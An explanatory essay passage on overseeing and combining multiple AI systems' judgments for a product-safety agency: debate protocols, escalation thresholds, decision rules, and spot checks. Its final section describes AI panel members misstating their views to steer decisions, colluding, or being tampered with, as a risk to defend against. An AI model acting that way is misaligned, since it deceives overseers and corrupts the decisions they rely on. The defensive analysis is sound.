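In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate as a way to supervise AI systems. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. A debate can also narrow a question until a weak judge can answer it. Suppose one side claims to know the sum of 1,000 numbers and the other says the total is wrong. The first side has to give a subtotal for each half, and the second says which subtotal is wrong. After about ten steps they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

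"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, could see only six pixels of each picture. When two opposing debaters chose the pixels, the judge identified the digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested ordinary-language debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about long stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%.

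These debates gave the judge facts it could not otherwise get. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakened in earlier experiments when the judge could also read the story. Part of the gain therefore probably came from finding the relevant passage rather than from the contest between arguments. Finding the passage still helps the agency if its judge has no time to read every test report.

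### When the judge sees the same material

The newer experiments mostly test the harder case, in which the debaters are more capable than the judge but have no secret evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments in three short statements each. The judges chose between two claims before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the 507 people in the study to start with a false general belief about the topic.

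The table shows how often the judges chose the true claim. The AI judges in it had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

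Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People who heard a single advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The result for people is encouraging but modest. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers among 92 people, and since they had two options, 53 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate seems to have undone the harm from false beliefs more than it taught people the truth. Most of the AI judges already knew the right answer, so they had less room to improve than to get worse.

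*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single advocate by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream scientific views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after hearing one advocate. An institution may therefore do worse by letting one fluent system explain its answer to an official than by showing the official no explanation.

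Accuracy after the debate rose further, to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined human judges' answers in small groups and weighted the answers by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not help. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to discuss until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Several judges should therefore vote separately, like the members of the original panel.

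Elasky and colleagues used a less artificial form of debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge with access to the whole problem then decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution without a critic, and scored the judge on a 0-to-100 scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

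The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one.

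Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an institution can test both conditions before it sets up a debate. It can also keep the debate short, because a single critique gave the whole gain and further rounds changed almost no verdicts. Adding a second defender without a critic didn't close the gap on the programming problems.

In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. An institution that trusts the critic could therefore use the critic's verdict and do about as well. A separate judge is worth adding when the institution has reason to doubt the critic, or when a person has to understand the basis for the decision.

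### Human arbiters in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have used human arbitration for decades. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a group decides. The alternative is to recall every woman whom either reader picks out, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms.

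In *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* (2008), Taylor and Potts reviewed the evidence and found that two readers with arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by about 8% and lowered the odds of recall by about 6%, compared with a single reader.

AI can replace one of the readers. In *Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Screening Mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an image, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers calculated that one radiologist with AI would have detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and led to about 4% fewer recalls. All three together detected 269.

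A later analysis, *Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), found that the arbiters recalled about 5% of the women whom only the AI system had flagged and 14% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI system's flag alone had cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. This is partly because the arbiters acted only on the most suspicious AI flags, but they were probably also too sceptical of the AI system or too trusting of their colleagues. Hiding the source of each flag from the arbiters would be one way to test this.

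The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, tested a different division of labour with about 106,000 women. In the intervention group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest, with the AI system's marks in view. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
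| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found between screenings per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The last row, from results published in January 2026, matters because extra detections could include harmless cancers. If screening misses fewer dangerous cancers, fewer should appear before the next appointment. The trial showed that the AI group did no worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to show that it did better. The trial supports using AI to decide how much human attention a case receives, but it doesn't test arbitration between an AI system and a person who disagree.

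### Opposing experts in court

Judges regularly have to choose between experts who know far more about the subject than they do. Traditionally, each side calls its own expert, and the other side's lawyer tries to discredit the testimony. The two experts may testify days apart and answer different questions, which makes their opinions hard to compare.

In *concurrent evidence*, which Australian courts and tribunals developed, the experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the hearing they testify side by side. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time, and each expert can comment on the other's answer and ask questions. Courts in England and Wales have had rules for this procedure since 2013.

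Hazel Genn evaluated an English pilot of concurrent evidence in *Getting to the Truth* (2013), and the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, surveyed judges, lawyers and experts about it in 2016. Most participants thought that the procedure saved time and made the experts' opinions easier to compare. Critics worry that it favours the more assertive expert. The evidence for the procedure mostly shows that participants were satisfied with it. Neither study could measure whether judges reached the right conclusion more often, because courts rarely learn the true answer afterwards.

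A court can also appoint its own expert. This removes the incentive to please whoever is paying, but it may move the decision from the judge to the expert. Cecil and Willging surveyed American federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993) and found that only about 20% had ever appointed one, most of them just once. The outcome was almost always consistent with the expert's advice. That may show that the experts were persuasive and right, but it also means that an expert's mistake would usually have decided the case.

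An outside AI judge is in much the same position as a court-appointed expert. If officials nearly always follow its ruling, requiring their signature adds little protection. Officials need to see the disputed point and each side's evidence, and they should record their own view before seeing the ruling.

### A ruling on the agency's product

The joint statement is the part of court practice most worth copying for the agency. The judge should receive a short list of the points on which A and D differ, with one argument from each side and a page reference for every factual claim. One critique of each argument is enough. The list might show that the dispute depends on whether the test used the same panel that the manufacturer sells. If the report gives different thicknesses for the two panels, even a judge with low general accuracy can settle that point by reading them.

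Often no single page settles the dispute and the judge has to weigh evidence, so its ruling is one more uncertain verdict. Suppose the judge picks the right side of such disputes 85% of the time, its errors are independent of the panel's, and it rules for approval. Its ruling multiplies the odds that the product meets the standard by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. This raises the probability from the 22% given by the accuracy-weighted vote to 61%, which is still below the 83% needed for approval.

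To justify approval in this case, the judge would have to be right about 95% of the time. That figure assumes the judge's errors are independent of A's, and the true requirement is probably higher because a judge who has read A's argument may repeat A's mistake. The agency can avoid this assumption by taking the products that split the panel, out of the 200 it has tested, and checking how often the judge's rulings for approval were right. If 80 products split the panel and the judge was right on 85% of them, that estimate would have a standard error of about four points. The figure for approvals alone would be less certain because it would rest on fewer products.

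## Acting when the answers still conflict

After the judge rules, the agency may still be far from certain, and its five systems may disagree as much as before. The agency can act without deciding which system is right, because quite different probabilities can lead to the same action.

### Decisions that don't need agreement

Let p be the probability that the product meets the standard. Using the agency's costs, the expected cost is 100(1 − p) for approval and 20p for rejection. The two are equal when p is 100/120, or about 0.833, which is the 83% needed for approval.

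No system gives a probability that high, so all five imply "do not approve", although three of them predict that the product will pass. The three-to-two vote was only on whether the product is more likely to pass than to fail.

Rejection is better than approval at every probability the panel gave, so approval is a *dominated* option. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that decision theorists agree on ruling out dominated options. Choosing among the remaining options is harder.

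The laboratory test gives the agency a third option, with a loss of 5 whatever the result. Rejection has a lower expected loss than testing if p is below 0.25, and approval has a lower expected loss than testing if p is above 0.95. The agency should test if p is between those values.

| System | Probability | Approve | Reject | Test | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 30 | 14 | 5 | Test |
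| C | 0.65 | 35 | 13 | 5 | Test |
| D | 0.15 | 85 | 3 | 5 | Reject |
| E | 0.20 | 80 | 4 | 5 | Reject |

The remaining conflict is over whether to reject the product now or test it first, and a mistake about that is much less serious than wrongly approving the product.

### Choosing between rejection and a test

The most familiar rule is to pool the probabilities and take the option with the lowest expected cost. At the arithmetic mean of 48%, rejection costs 9.6 and the test costs 5, so the agency should test. At the 22% from the accuracy-weighted vote, rejection costs 4.4 and is slightly better. The decision therefore depends on the pooling rule, and a single number hides how far apart the systems were. But the possible loss is small, since testing adds 0.6 to the expected cost if 22% is right, and rejecting without a test adds 4.6 if 48% is right.

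A second rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave its standard form in 1989, is to keep a whole set of probabilities rather than pool them. The decision maker judges each option by its worst expected cost within the set. For the agency, the worst expected costs are 85 for approval, 14 for rejection and 5 for the test, so the rule selects the test.

This rule can be too cautious, because it ignores how well the other options would have done. If the test cost 12, the rule would still choose it, since 12 is less than 14. That would save 2 if A is right and waste 9 if D is right. But the set doesn't have to include every system's answer, and the agency can leave out members with poor records. It may also want the extra caution where one bad outcome would be intolerable.

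*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in the early 1950s, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is its expected cost minus the cost of the best option at the same probability. The maximum regret is 2 for testing (if D is right), 9 for rejection (if A or B is right) and 82 for approval (if D is right). The rule therefore also chooses testing, but it would choose rejection if the test cost 12.

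The highest price at which the agency should pay for a test therefore depends on the rule.

| Rule | Test if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at the arithmetic mean | 9.6 |
| Worst case | 14 |
| Minimax regret | 8.5 |

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for minimax regret in public policy. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) argues that an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whichever possibility is true. The agency can use the rule without deciding which system's account is right. However, Manski concedes that it can then call its choice reasonable but not optimal.

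An old objection to using regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others, because it can lower the best available cost. Adding an option can't make rejection better than testing in the agency's case. A test never costs more than 5, so its regret can't exceed 5 unless some option has a negative cost, and rejection's maximum regret is already 9. For the same reason, adding a sixth system couldn't make rejection better, whatever probability it gave.

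Other objections matter more in larger problems than in this one, where a small table is enough to compare three options under five probabilities. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) points out that exact solutions are known in very few cases, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that one problem can have many. Both papers concern rules that use sample data to choose a treatment.

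*Identification Design* (2025) shows that, in the treatment problems it studies, whoever controls the information can steer a regret-minimising decision maker to any option, unless the decision maker is willing to choose at random. Randomising would also lower the agency's maximum regret slightly, from 2 to about 1.6, if it tested with probability 9/11 and rejected otherwise. But a public body would struggle to explain a random decision to a manufacturer. Fixing the panel and the documents before anyone sees an answer is probably a better protection against such steering.

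Minimax regret also gives a system with a poor record as much influence as one with a good record. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest multiplying the regret under each possibility by a weight from 0 to 1 that expresses how seriously to take that possibility. These weights are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. If the agency gives D a weight of 1, rejection beats testing only if A and B each get less than about 0.22 and C gets less than 0.25. Dominitz and Manski also allow for a possibility that nobody has listed, as when the whole panel is wrong. They leave open whether decision makers will find such weights useful.

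If the agency works from the stated probabilities and their mean, the test is the best choice under all three rules at its actual price of 5. The case for rejecting without a test depends on the accuracy weights, which give 22%, or 11% if A, B and C are copies. At 11%, rejection is cheaper than testing by 2.8. The agency should test the product unless its trial set gives it good reason to trust the lower figures.

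### The same recommendation for incompatible reasons

The five systems' agreement against approval is reassuring because the agency applied the same costs to all their probabilities. Agreement is less reassuring when each system uses its own values. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this problem *spurious unanimity*, in which people recommend the same act for reasons that can't all be right.

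*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites a 2004 example from Gilboa and others in which two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political version. Supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them, so both sides support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, although at least one side must be wrong.

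The same thing can happen when an agency asks AI systems what to do. Suppose one system gives a product a 95% chance of passing and recommends approval based on the agency's own costs. Another gives it a 60% chance but treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, so it also recommends approval. At the average probability of 77.5%, using the agency's costs, approval has an expected cost of 22.5 and rejection 15.5. Rejection is therefore the better choice given the agency's values and the average of the systems' beliefs, even though both systems recommended approval.

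*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) deals with this by giving weight to unanimity only for pairs of options where differences in taste can't distort the comparison. Asking an AI panel only for probabilities is a simpler remedy for differing values.

Even identical probabilities can mislead if the systems have different evidence. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses it with a three-horse race. One adviser knows only that horse 1 can't win, and another knows only that horse 2 can't. Both give horse 3 a 50% chance, so both think a bet on horse 3 is as good as a bet on the other two together. But their combined evidence shows that horse 3 will win. The agency should therefore compare the systems' evidence even when their probabilities match.

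### When to answer and when to escalate

An agency that handles thousands of products needs a standing rule for which answers to accept and which cases to escalate. *Chow's rule*, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, gives the best threshold when the probabilities are exact. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and escalation a penalty of c, the system should answer only when the most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version that covers any number of options and lets the penalty for escalation vary from case to case.

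Wrongly approving a product is worse than wrongly rejecting one, so the agency needs two thresholds. It must be at least 95% sure that the product passes to approve it without a test (1 − 5/100), and at least 75% sure that it fails to reject it without one (1 − 5/20).

Real systems don't supply exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if they do. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others in which the rule did badly when the probabilities were far off. But the rule's decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. For the agency, an error matters if it turns 90% into 96%, but not if it turns 99% into 97%.

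DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If a system overstates its confidence by ten points, the agency will reject some products that have only a 65% chance of failing. Each of those rejections has an expected cost of 7, while a test would have cost 5.

The agency should calculate this itself instead of asking a system whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. They estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half its cases. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would have escalated most cases even if it had been told that the prediction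 was certain. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

The two researchers also told some models that a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. With that instruction and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to do the calculation was almost perfect, but its score fell to about 84% when it had to estimate its own accuracy. A program can compare a probability with a threshold without any of these errors.

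### Setting the threshold on known cases

The agency compares thresholds on a trial set of products it has already tested. It calculates the pooled probability for each product, tries a range of thresholds, and records the share of cases answered and the accuracy of those answers at each threshold. A stricter threshold usually raises accuracy but leaves more cases to escalate.

A system can decide whether to accept an answer by how many models agree on it, instead of by its estimated probability. Liu measured the trade-off between two such rules for a panel of four models, one accepting an answer only if all four gave it and the other if at least three did.

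| Test | Accuracy if all are answered | Four agree: answered / right | Three or more agree: answered / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% / 98.5% | 98.8% / 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% / 99.5% | 94.2% / 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% / 92.5% | 71.8% / 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% / 100% | 50.0% / 100% |

The perfect scores in the last row are based on 10 and 15 problems. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, even this panel's unanimous answers were often wrong, so no agreement threshold could have made it reliable there.

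The agency should judge each possible threshold by the cases it would add, because average accuracy can make a loose threshold look better than it is. On OlympiadBench, relaxing the rule from four votes to three lowers accuracy by only 3.7 points, but accuracy on the extra questions that the looser rule accepts is just 78%. Accepting them makes sense only if escalating a question is more than 22% as bad as getting it wrong.

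### A guarantee and its conditions

A threshold may have worked on the trial set by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that accounts for this. Models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and the aim was to match the human majority at a chosen rate, such as 90%, on the cases they answered.

The method starts with the strictest threshold and works down. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the labelled cases above it and calculates an upper limit that the true error rate would exceed only 10% of the time. It stops before that limit passes the target. If 100 labelled cases lie above a threshold and four are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the upper limit is about 7.8%, so the threshold would meet a 10% target but not a 5% one.

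High targets therefore require a lot of data. To approve products without a test, the agency would need an upper limit of 5% on wrong approvals, which takes at least 45 tested products above the threshold with no failures, or 77 with one. It can accept an error rate of 25% for rejections, so nine products without a mistake are enough.

Jung and colleagues measured a model's confidence by asking it to imitate several human judges, each represented by a few examples of past choices, and checking how much the imitations agreed. They began with a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If no model was confident enough, they left the case unanswered.

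They set the thresholds on 500 labelled cases and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries, with a target of 90%, the method answered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of the repetitions. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it claimed 90% confidence met the target in only 42.0% of them. Using GPT-4 with the threshold that just met the target on the labelled cases, without an upper limit, met it in 47.5%.

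How much the method saves depends on what it is compared with. On chatbot replies, with a target of 85% and five imitations of human judges, Jung and colleagues spent 43% less than they would have using GPT-4 with the same five imitations, but 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. With a single imitation, the method cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once per case and covered almost as many cases.

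The guarantee has limits that an institution could easily overlook. It requires the labelled cases to come from the same source as the future ones. Jung and colleagues tested one exception, using replies from chatbots that did not appear in the labelled set, and the target still held more than 90% of the time. That result is weak evidence about a new type of product or a revised fire standard. The guarantee also applies to the answered cases as a group, so accuracy could be far below the target for one kind of product. And it only covers agreement with people, which is the right aim for judging preferences but not for deciding whether a product burns.

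### Does disagreement pick out the right cases?

Escalation is worthwhile only if the escalated cases are the ones the panel would have got wrong. Several tests from 2026 compare disagreement with simpler ways of choosing which cases to escalate, and the results are mixed.

*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports one of the better results, for a system that had Gemini answer each question three times and used Claude's answer whenever the three differed. The system scored 82.03, compared with 80.22 for Gemini's best single run and 80.33 for a vote among five Gemini answers and Claude's. Accepting Claude's answer only when it matched Gemini's majority lowered the score to 79.82, because it removed the cases in which Claude could correct Gemini. The system responded to disagreement among Gemini's own answers rather than between the two models,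 and its gain of less than two points may not carry over to other tasks.

Disagreement between near-copies of a model is a poor signal of when to use a larger model. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared the answers of a small model stored at higher and lower numerical precision. Sending a fifth of the questions to a larger model based on their disagreement gave 54.7% accuracy, while sending a random fifth gave 53.0%. The small model's own uncertainty was a better guide. Because measuring it takes no extra computation, 44% of questions could go to the larger model for the same total computing effort, which raised accuracy to 59.3%.

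When the first model is weak, escalation can do little to reduce use of the stronger judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a fast model that judged pairs of answers and escalated to a stronger judge when its confidence was low or when reversing the order of the pair changed its verdict. The researchers set the threshold on 30% of the questions and tested it unchanged on the rest. Escalating these cases beat escalating the same number at random by 1.5 to 5 points. On one benchmark, the method came within a point of the stronger judge, but only by sending that judge 80% of the cases.

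An uncertainty estimate can also be useless for deciding which cases to escalate. *CreateScore* (2026) tested a system for screening job applications that escalated decisions based on a statistical estimate of its uncertainty. The small model differed from the reference model on 16.2% of the escalated decisions and 19.4% of the others, so escalation was no better than chance at finding errors. The estimate measured how predictable a criterion was for a whole group of candidates, so it was a poor guide to whether the model had misread a particular application.

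More escalation doesn't always help. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), escalating 20% to 30% of cases gave the best results for three kinds of false statement, but any escalation made the results worse for another kind. An institution should also compare its rule with escalating everything. *Probability Contracts* (2026) used disagreement between two ways of asking for a probability to decide which cases to escalate. When this rule answered half the cases and an escalation was counted as a tenth as bad as a mistake, escalating every case would have been better.

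Once a panel has debated its way to agreement, the system needs a sign other than disagreement that the answer may be wrong. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) averages the probabilities that members state after the debate and keeps every answer above a cut-off. The cut-off is set on labelled cases so that the right answer is kept about 95% of the time. If only one answer is left, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person. On one knowledge test, this method flagged 81.9% of the debates that ended in a wrong consensus. Simpler thresholds could catch as many, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds if the debate stops as soon as one answer is left.

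The person who receives an escalated case may not be able to settle it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human readers who classified texts. In the studies where people were fairly consistent, the models' agreement with a human reader fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models disagreed most with one another on texts that divided people. In such cases, a single reviewer only adds another opinion, so the institution may have to rewrite the category or, like the agency, find a test.

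### Why unanimous answers need spot checks

An escalation rule based on disagreement does not catch errors that the models share. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored about 1,000 short answers. They disagreed on 155 and made the same mistake on 89. If people had reviewed every disagreement and settled it correctly, those 89 mistakes would still have remained, more than half of the 154 that the most accurate model made.

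High agreement among models doesn't prove that their answers are good. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), models diagnosed why pupils had gone wrong in mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than two human raters did before discussing their differences. Yet the models' consensus matched the final human judgment no better than the best single model did (0.57 for the consensus and 0.60 for the single model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

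Some procedures first compare the panel's verdicts with people's. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes that two people classify about 10% to 20% of the records in a literature review. The models' unanimous verdicts then settle most of the other records, and people decide those still unsettled. This comparison measures the models' shared errors at the start, but it won't detect a later change.

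The agency should therefore keep sending some randomly chosen unanimous cases to the laboratory. Picking the least confident ones would miss the mistakes that all the systems make confidently. If one in ten unanimous approvals is wrong, 22 random tests have a 90% chance of finding at least one. They cost 110, slightly more than a single wrong approval. If the error rate turns out to be above 5%, the agency should test every product the panel would approve, because each test then saves more than it costs on average.

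### What another opinion or test is worth

Information is worth paying for only if it could change what the agency does. The laboratory test is conclusive, so its value is the expected cost of the best action without it. At a pooled probability of 48%, the best action is rejection and the test is worth 9.6. At 22%, the test is worth 4.4, which is less than its price. Its value peaks at 16.7 when the probability is 83%, because approval and rejection are equally good there. This peak is well above 50%, the probability at which the agency is least sure about the product.

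Resolving the systems' disagreement is worth much less. Suppose one of the five stated probabilities is correct, each is equally likely to be correct, and a perfect judge could tell the agency which one is. The agency would test if the judge named A, B or C, and reject the product if the judge named D or E. Its average cost would be 4.4, compared with 5 if it tests without asking, so the ruling is worth 0.6. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of information by how much it lowers the maximum regret. By that measure, the ruling is worth at most 2, since the test's maximum regret would fall from 2 to 0.

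A sixth system is also worth little here. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, its errors are independent of the panel's, and the pooled probability is 48%. If the laboratory were closed, the system's opinion would be worth nothing, because even a vote for approval would raise the probability only to 79%, and the agency would still reject the product. With the laboratory open, a vote against the product would lower the probability to 19% and save the agency a test, which makes the opinion worth 0.64 on average.

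If the pooled probability were 22%, the same opinion would be worth 1.86, because a vote for approval would raise the probability to 53% and lead the agency to test a product it would otherwise have rejected. These figures assume independent errors, and a sixth system that always repeats D's verdict would be worth nothing.

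## Guarding against strategic or compromised members

Every rule so far assumes that the agency's five systems try to answer correctly, but one of them may not. A system may misstate its view to steer the agency toward a particular result, or someone may have tampered with it. A system may also copy another's answer, which adds a vote but no information. Several systems may share an interest in the result, for example because they come from a company that does business with the manufacturer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that most software for combining language models ignores these possibilities and treats every error as unintentional.

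### When honest voting doesn't pay

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members vote honestly, each for the answer its own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that honest voting isn't always rational, even when all members want the group to choose the better option. Honest voting is an *equilibrium* if no member can improve the result by changing its own vote while the others stay honest.

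Suppose an agency approves a product only if three AI systems all vote for approval. Half of all products meet the standard, each system is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each system aims to make the panel right as often as possible. System X has evidence that a product fails the standard. Its vote changes the result only if the other two vote for approval, so X can reason as if they do. If the other two follow their evidence, there are two pieces of evidence for the product and one against, which leaves a 70% chance that it meets the standard. X should therefore vote for approval despite its own evidence. If X always votes for approval and the other two keep following their evidence, the panel's accuracy rises from 65.8% to 70%. But if all three always vote for approval, the panel approves everything and is right half the time.

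Under a majority vote, X's vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their evidence then cancels out, so X does best by following its own. The panel is right 78.4% of the time. If a rule makes the best use of honest votes, a member that shares the panel's goal can't improve the result by misreporting, because misreporting is equivalent to applying a different rule to the same evidence.

The systems' goal must also match the voting rule if they are to vote honestly. Without a laboratory test, the agency's costs make approval worthwhile only if the probability that it is correct exceeds 83%. Three votes for approval imply a probability of 93% and two imply 70%, so the agency should require all three. A system that shared the agency's costs would vote honestly under this rule, but one that aimed only for a correct verdict would not.

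The agency can avoid most of this problem by asking each system for its own probability and scoring it on its own record, not on the panel's result. The Brier score rewards honesty. If D believes the chance of passing is 15%, its expected score is 0.128 for reporting 15% and 0.150, which is worse, for reporting 0%. This doesn't help if D's stake in the decision outweighs its score.

### How far one report can move the result

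The pooling rule determines how much damage one false report can do. The table shows what happens if E or A replaces its probability with an extreme one.

| Reports | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| E says 0.9999 instead of 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| A says 0.0001 instead of 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

E's false report moves the mean by 16 points and the median by only 5. It also lifts the log-odds mean above the 83% needed for approval, although no other system gave a probability above 70%.

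In the last row, the median moves further than the mean because the panel is split. The median stays within the range of the honest answers as long as fewer than half the members are dishonest, but that guarantee is weak when the panel's answers run from 15% to 70%.

Weighting members by the confidence they report makes a group more vulnerable to dishonest members. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that such weighting assumes dishonest members will report their confidence honestly. In the paper's own method, the members that receive an answer assess how much confidence it deserves.

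### The limit from fault-tolerant computing

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease represented a group with faulty members as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A traitor can do anything, including sending different messages to different generals. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

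Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals can't reliably coordinate if one is a traitor. The commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. Always obeying the commander works if the second lieutenant is the traitor. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant follows the same rule, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

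Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order the commander gave them, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the other two report the true order and outvote him. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they see the same three reports and make the same choice. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because a traitor can no longer misquote someone else.

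By this standard, five systems can tolerate one faulty member, and tolerating two would take seven. The limit applies to members that must agree by messaging one another. If the agency collects every answer itself, there is only one record of each system's answer, so no system can give different answers to different members.

The result guarantees that honest members agree, but not that they are right. If all five systems share a misconception, they can follow the protocol and still agree on the wrong answer. The result also doesn't help much when honest members disagree. If C is faulty, the other four are split two to two, and C's vote decides the outcome.

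Language models may also fail to agree when no member is malicious. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 copies of a small model to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, even though no copy had a stake in which number was chosen. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 75.4% of its runs when the instructions didn't mention malicious members and in 59.1% when they warned that there might be some, although there were none.

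When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four faulty members to eight honest ones, the groups agreed less often but rarely settled on an invalid number. But the faulty members had instructions to prevent agreement, so the experiment shows little about members that try to steer a group toward a particular answer.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models often tolerated more malicious members than the one-third limit allows, including six out of seven on school arithmetic. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible behaviour on any question. In arithmetic, an honest model can check the answer itself, however many others get it wrong.

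### Rewarding reports when nobody knows the answer

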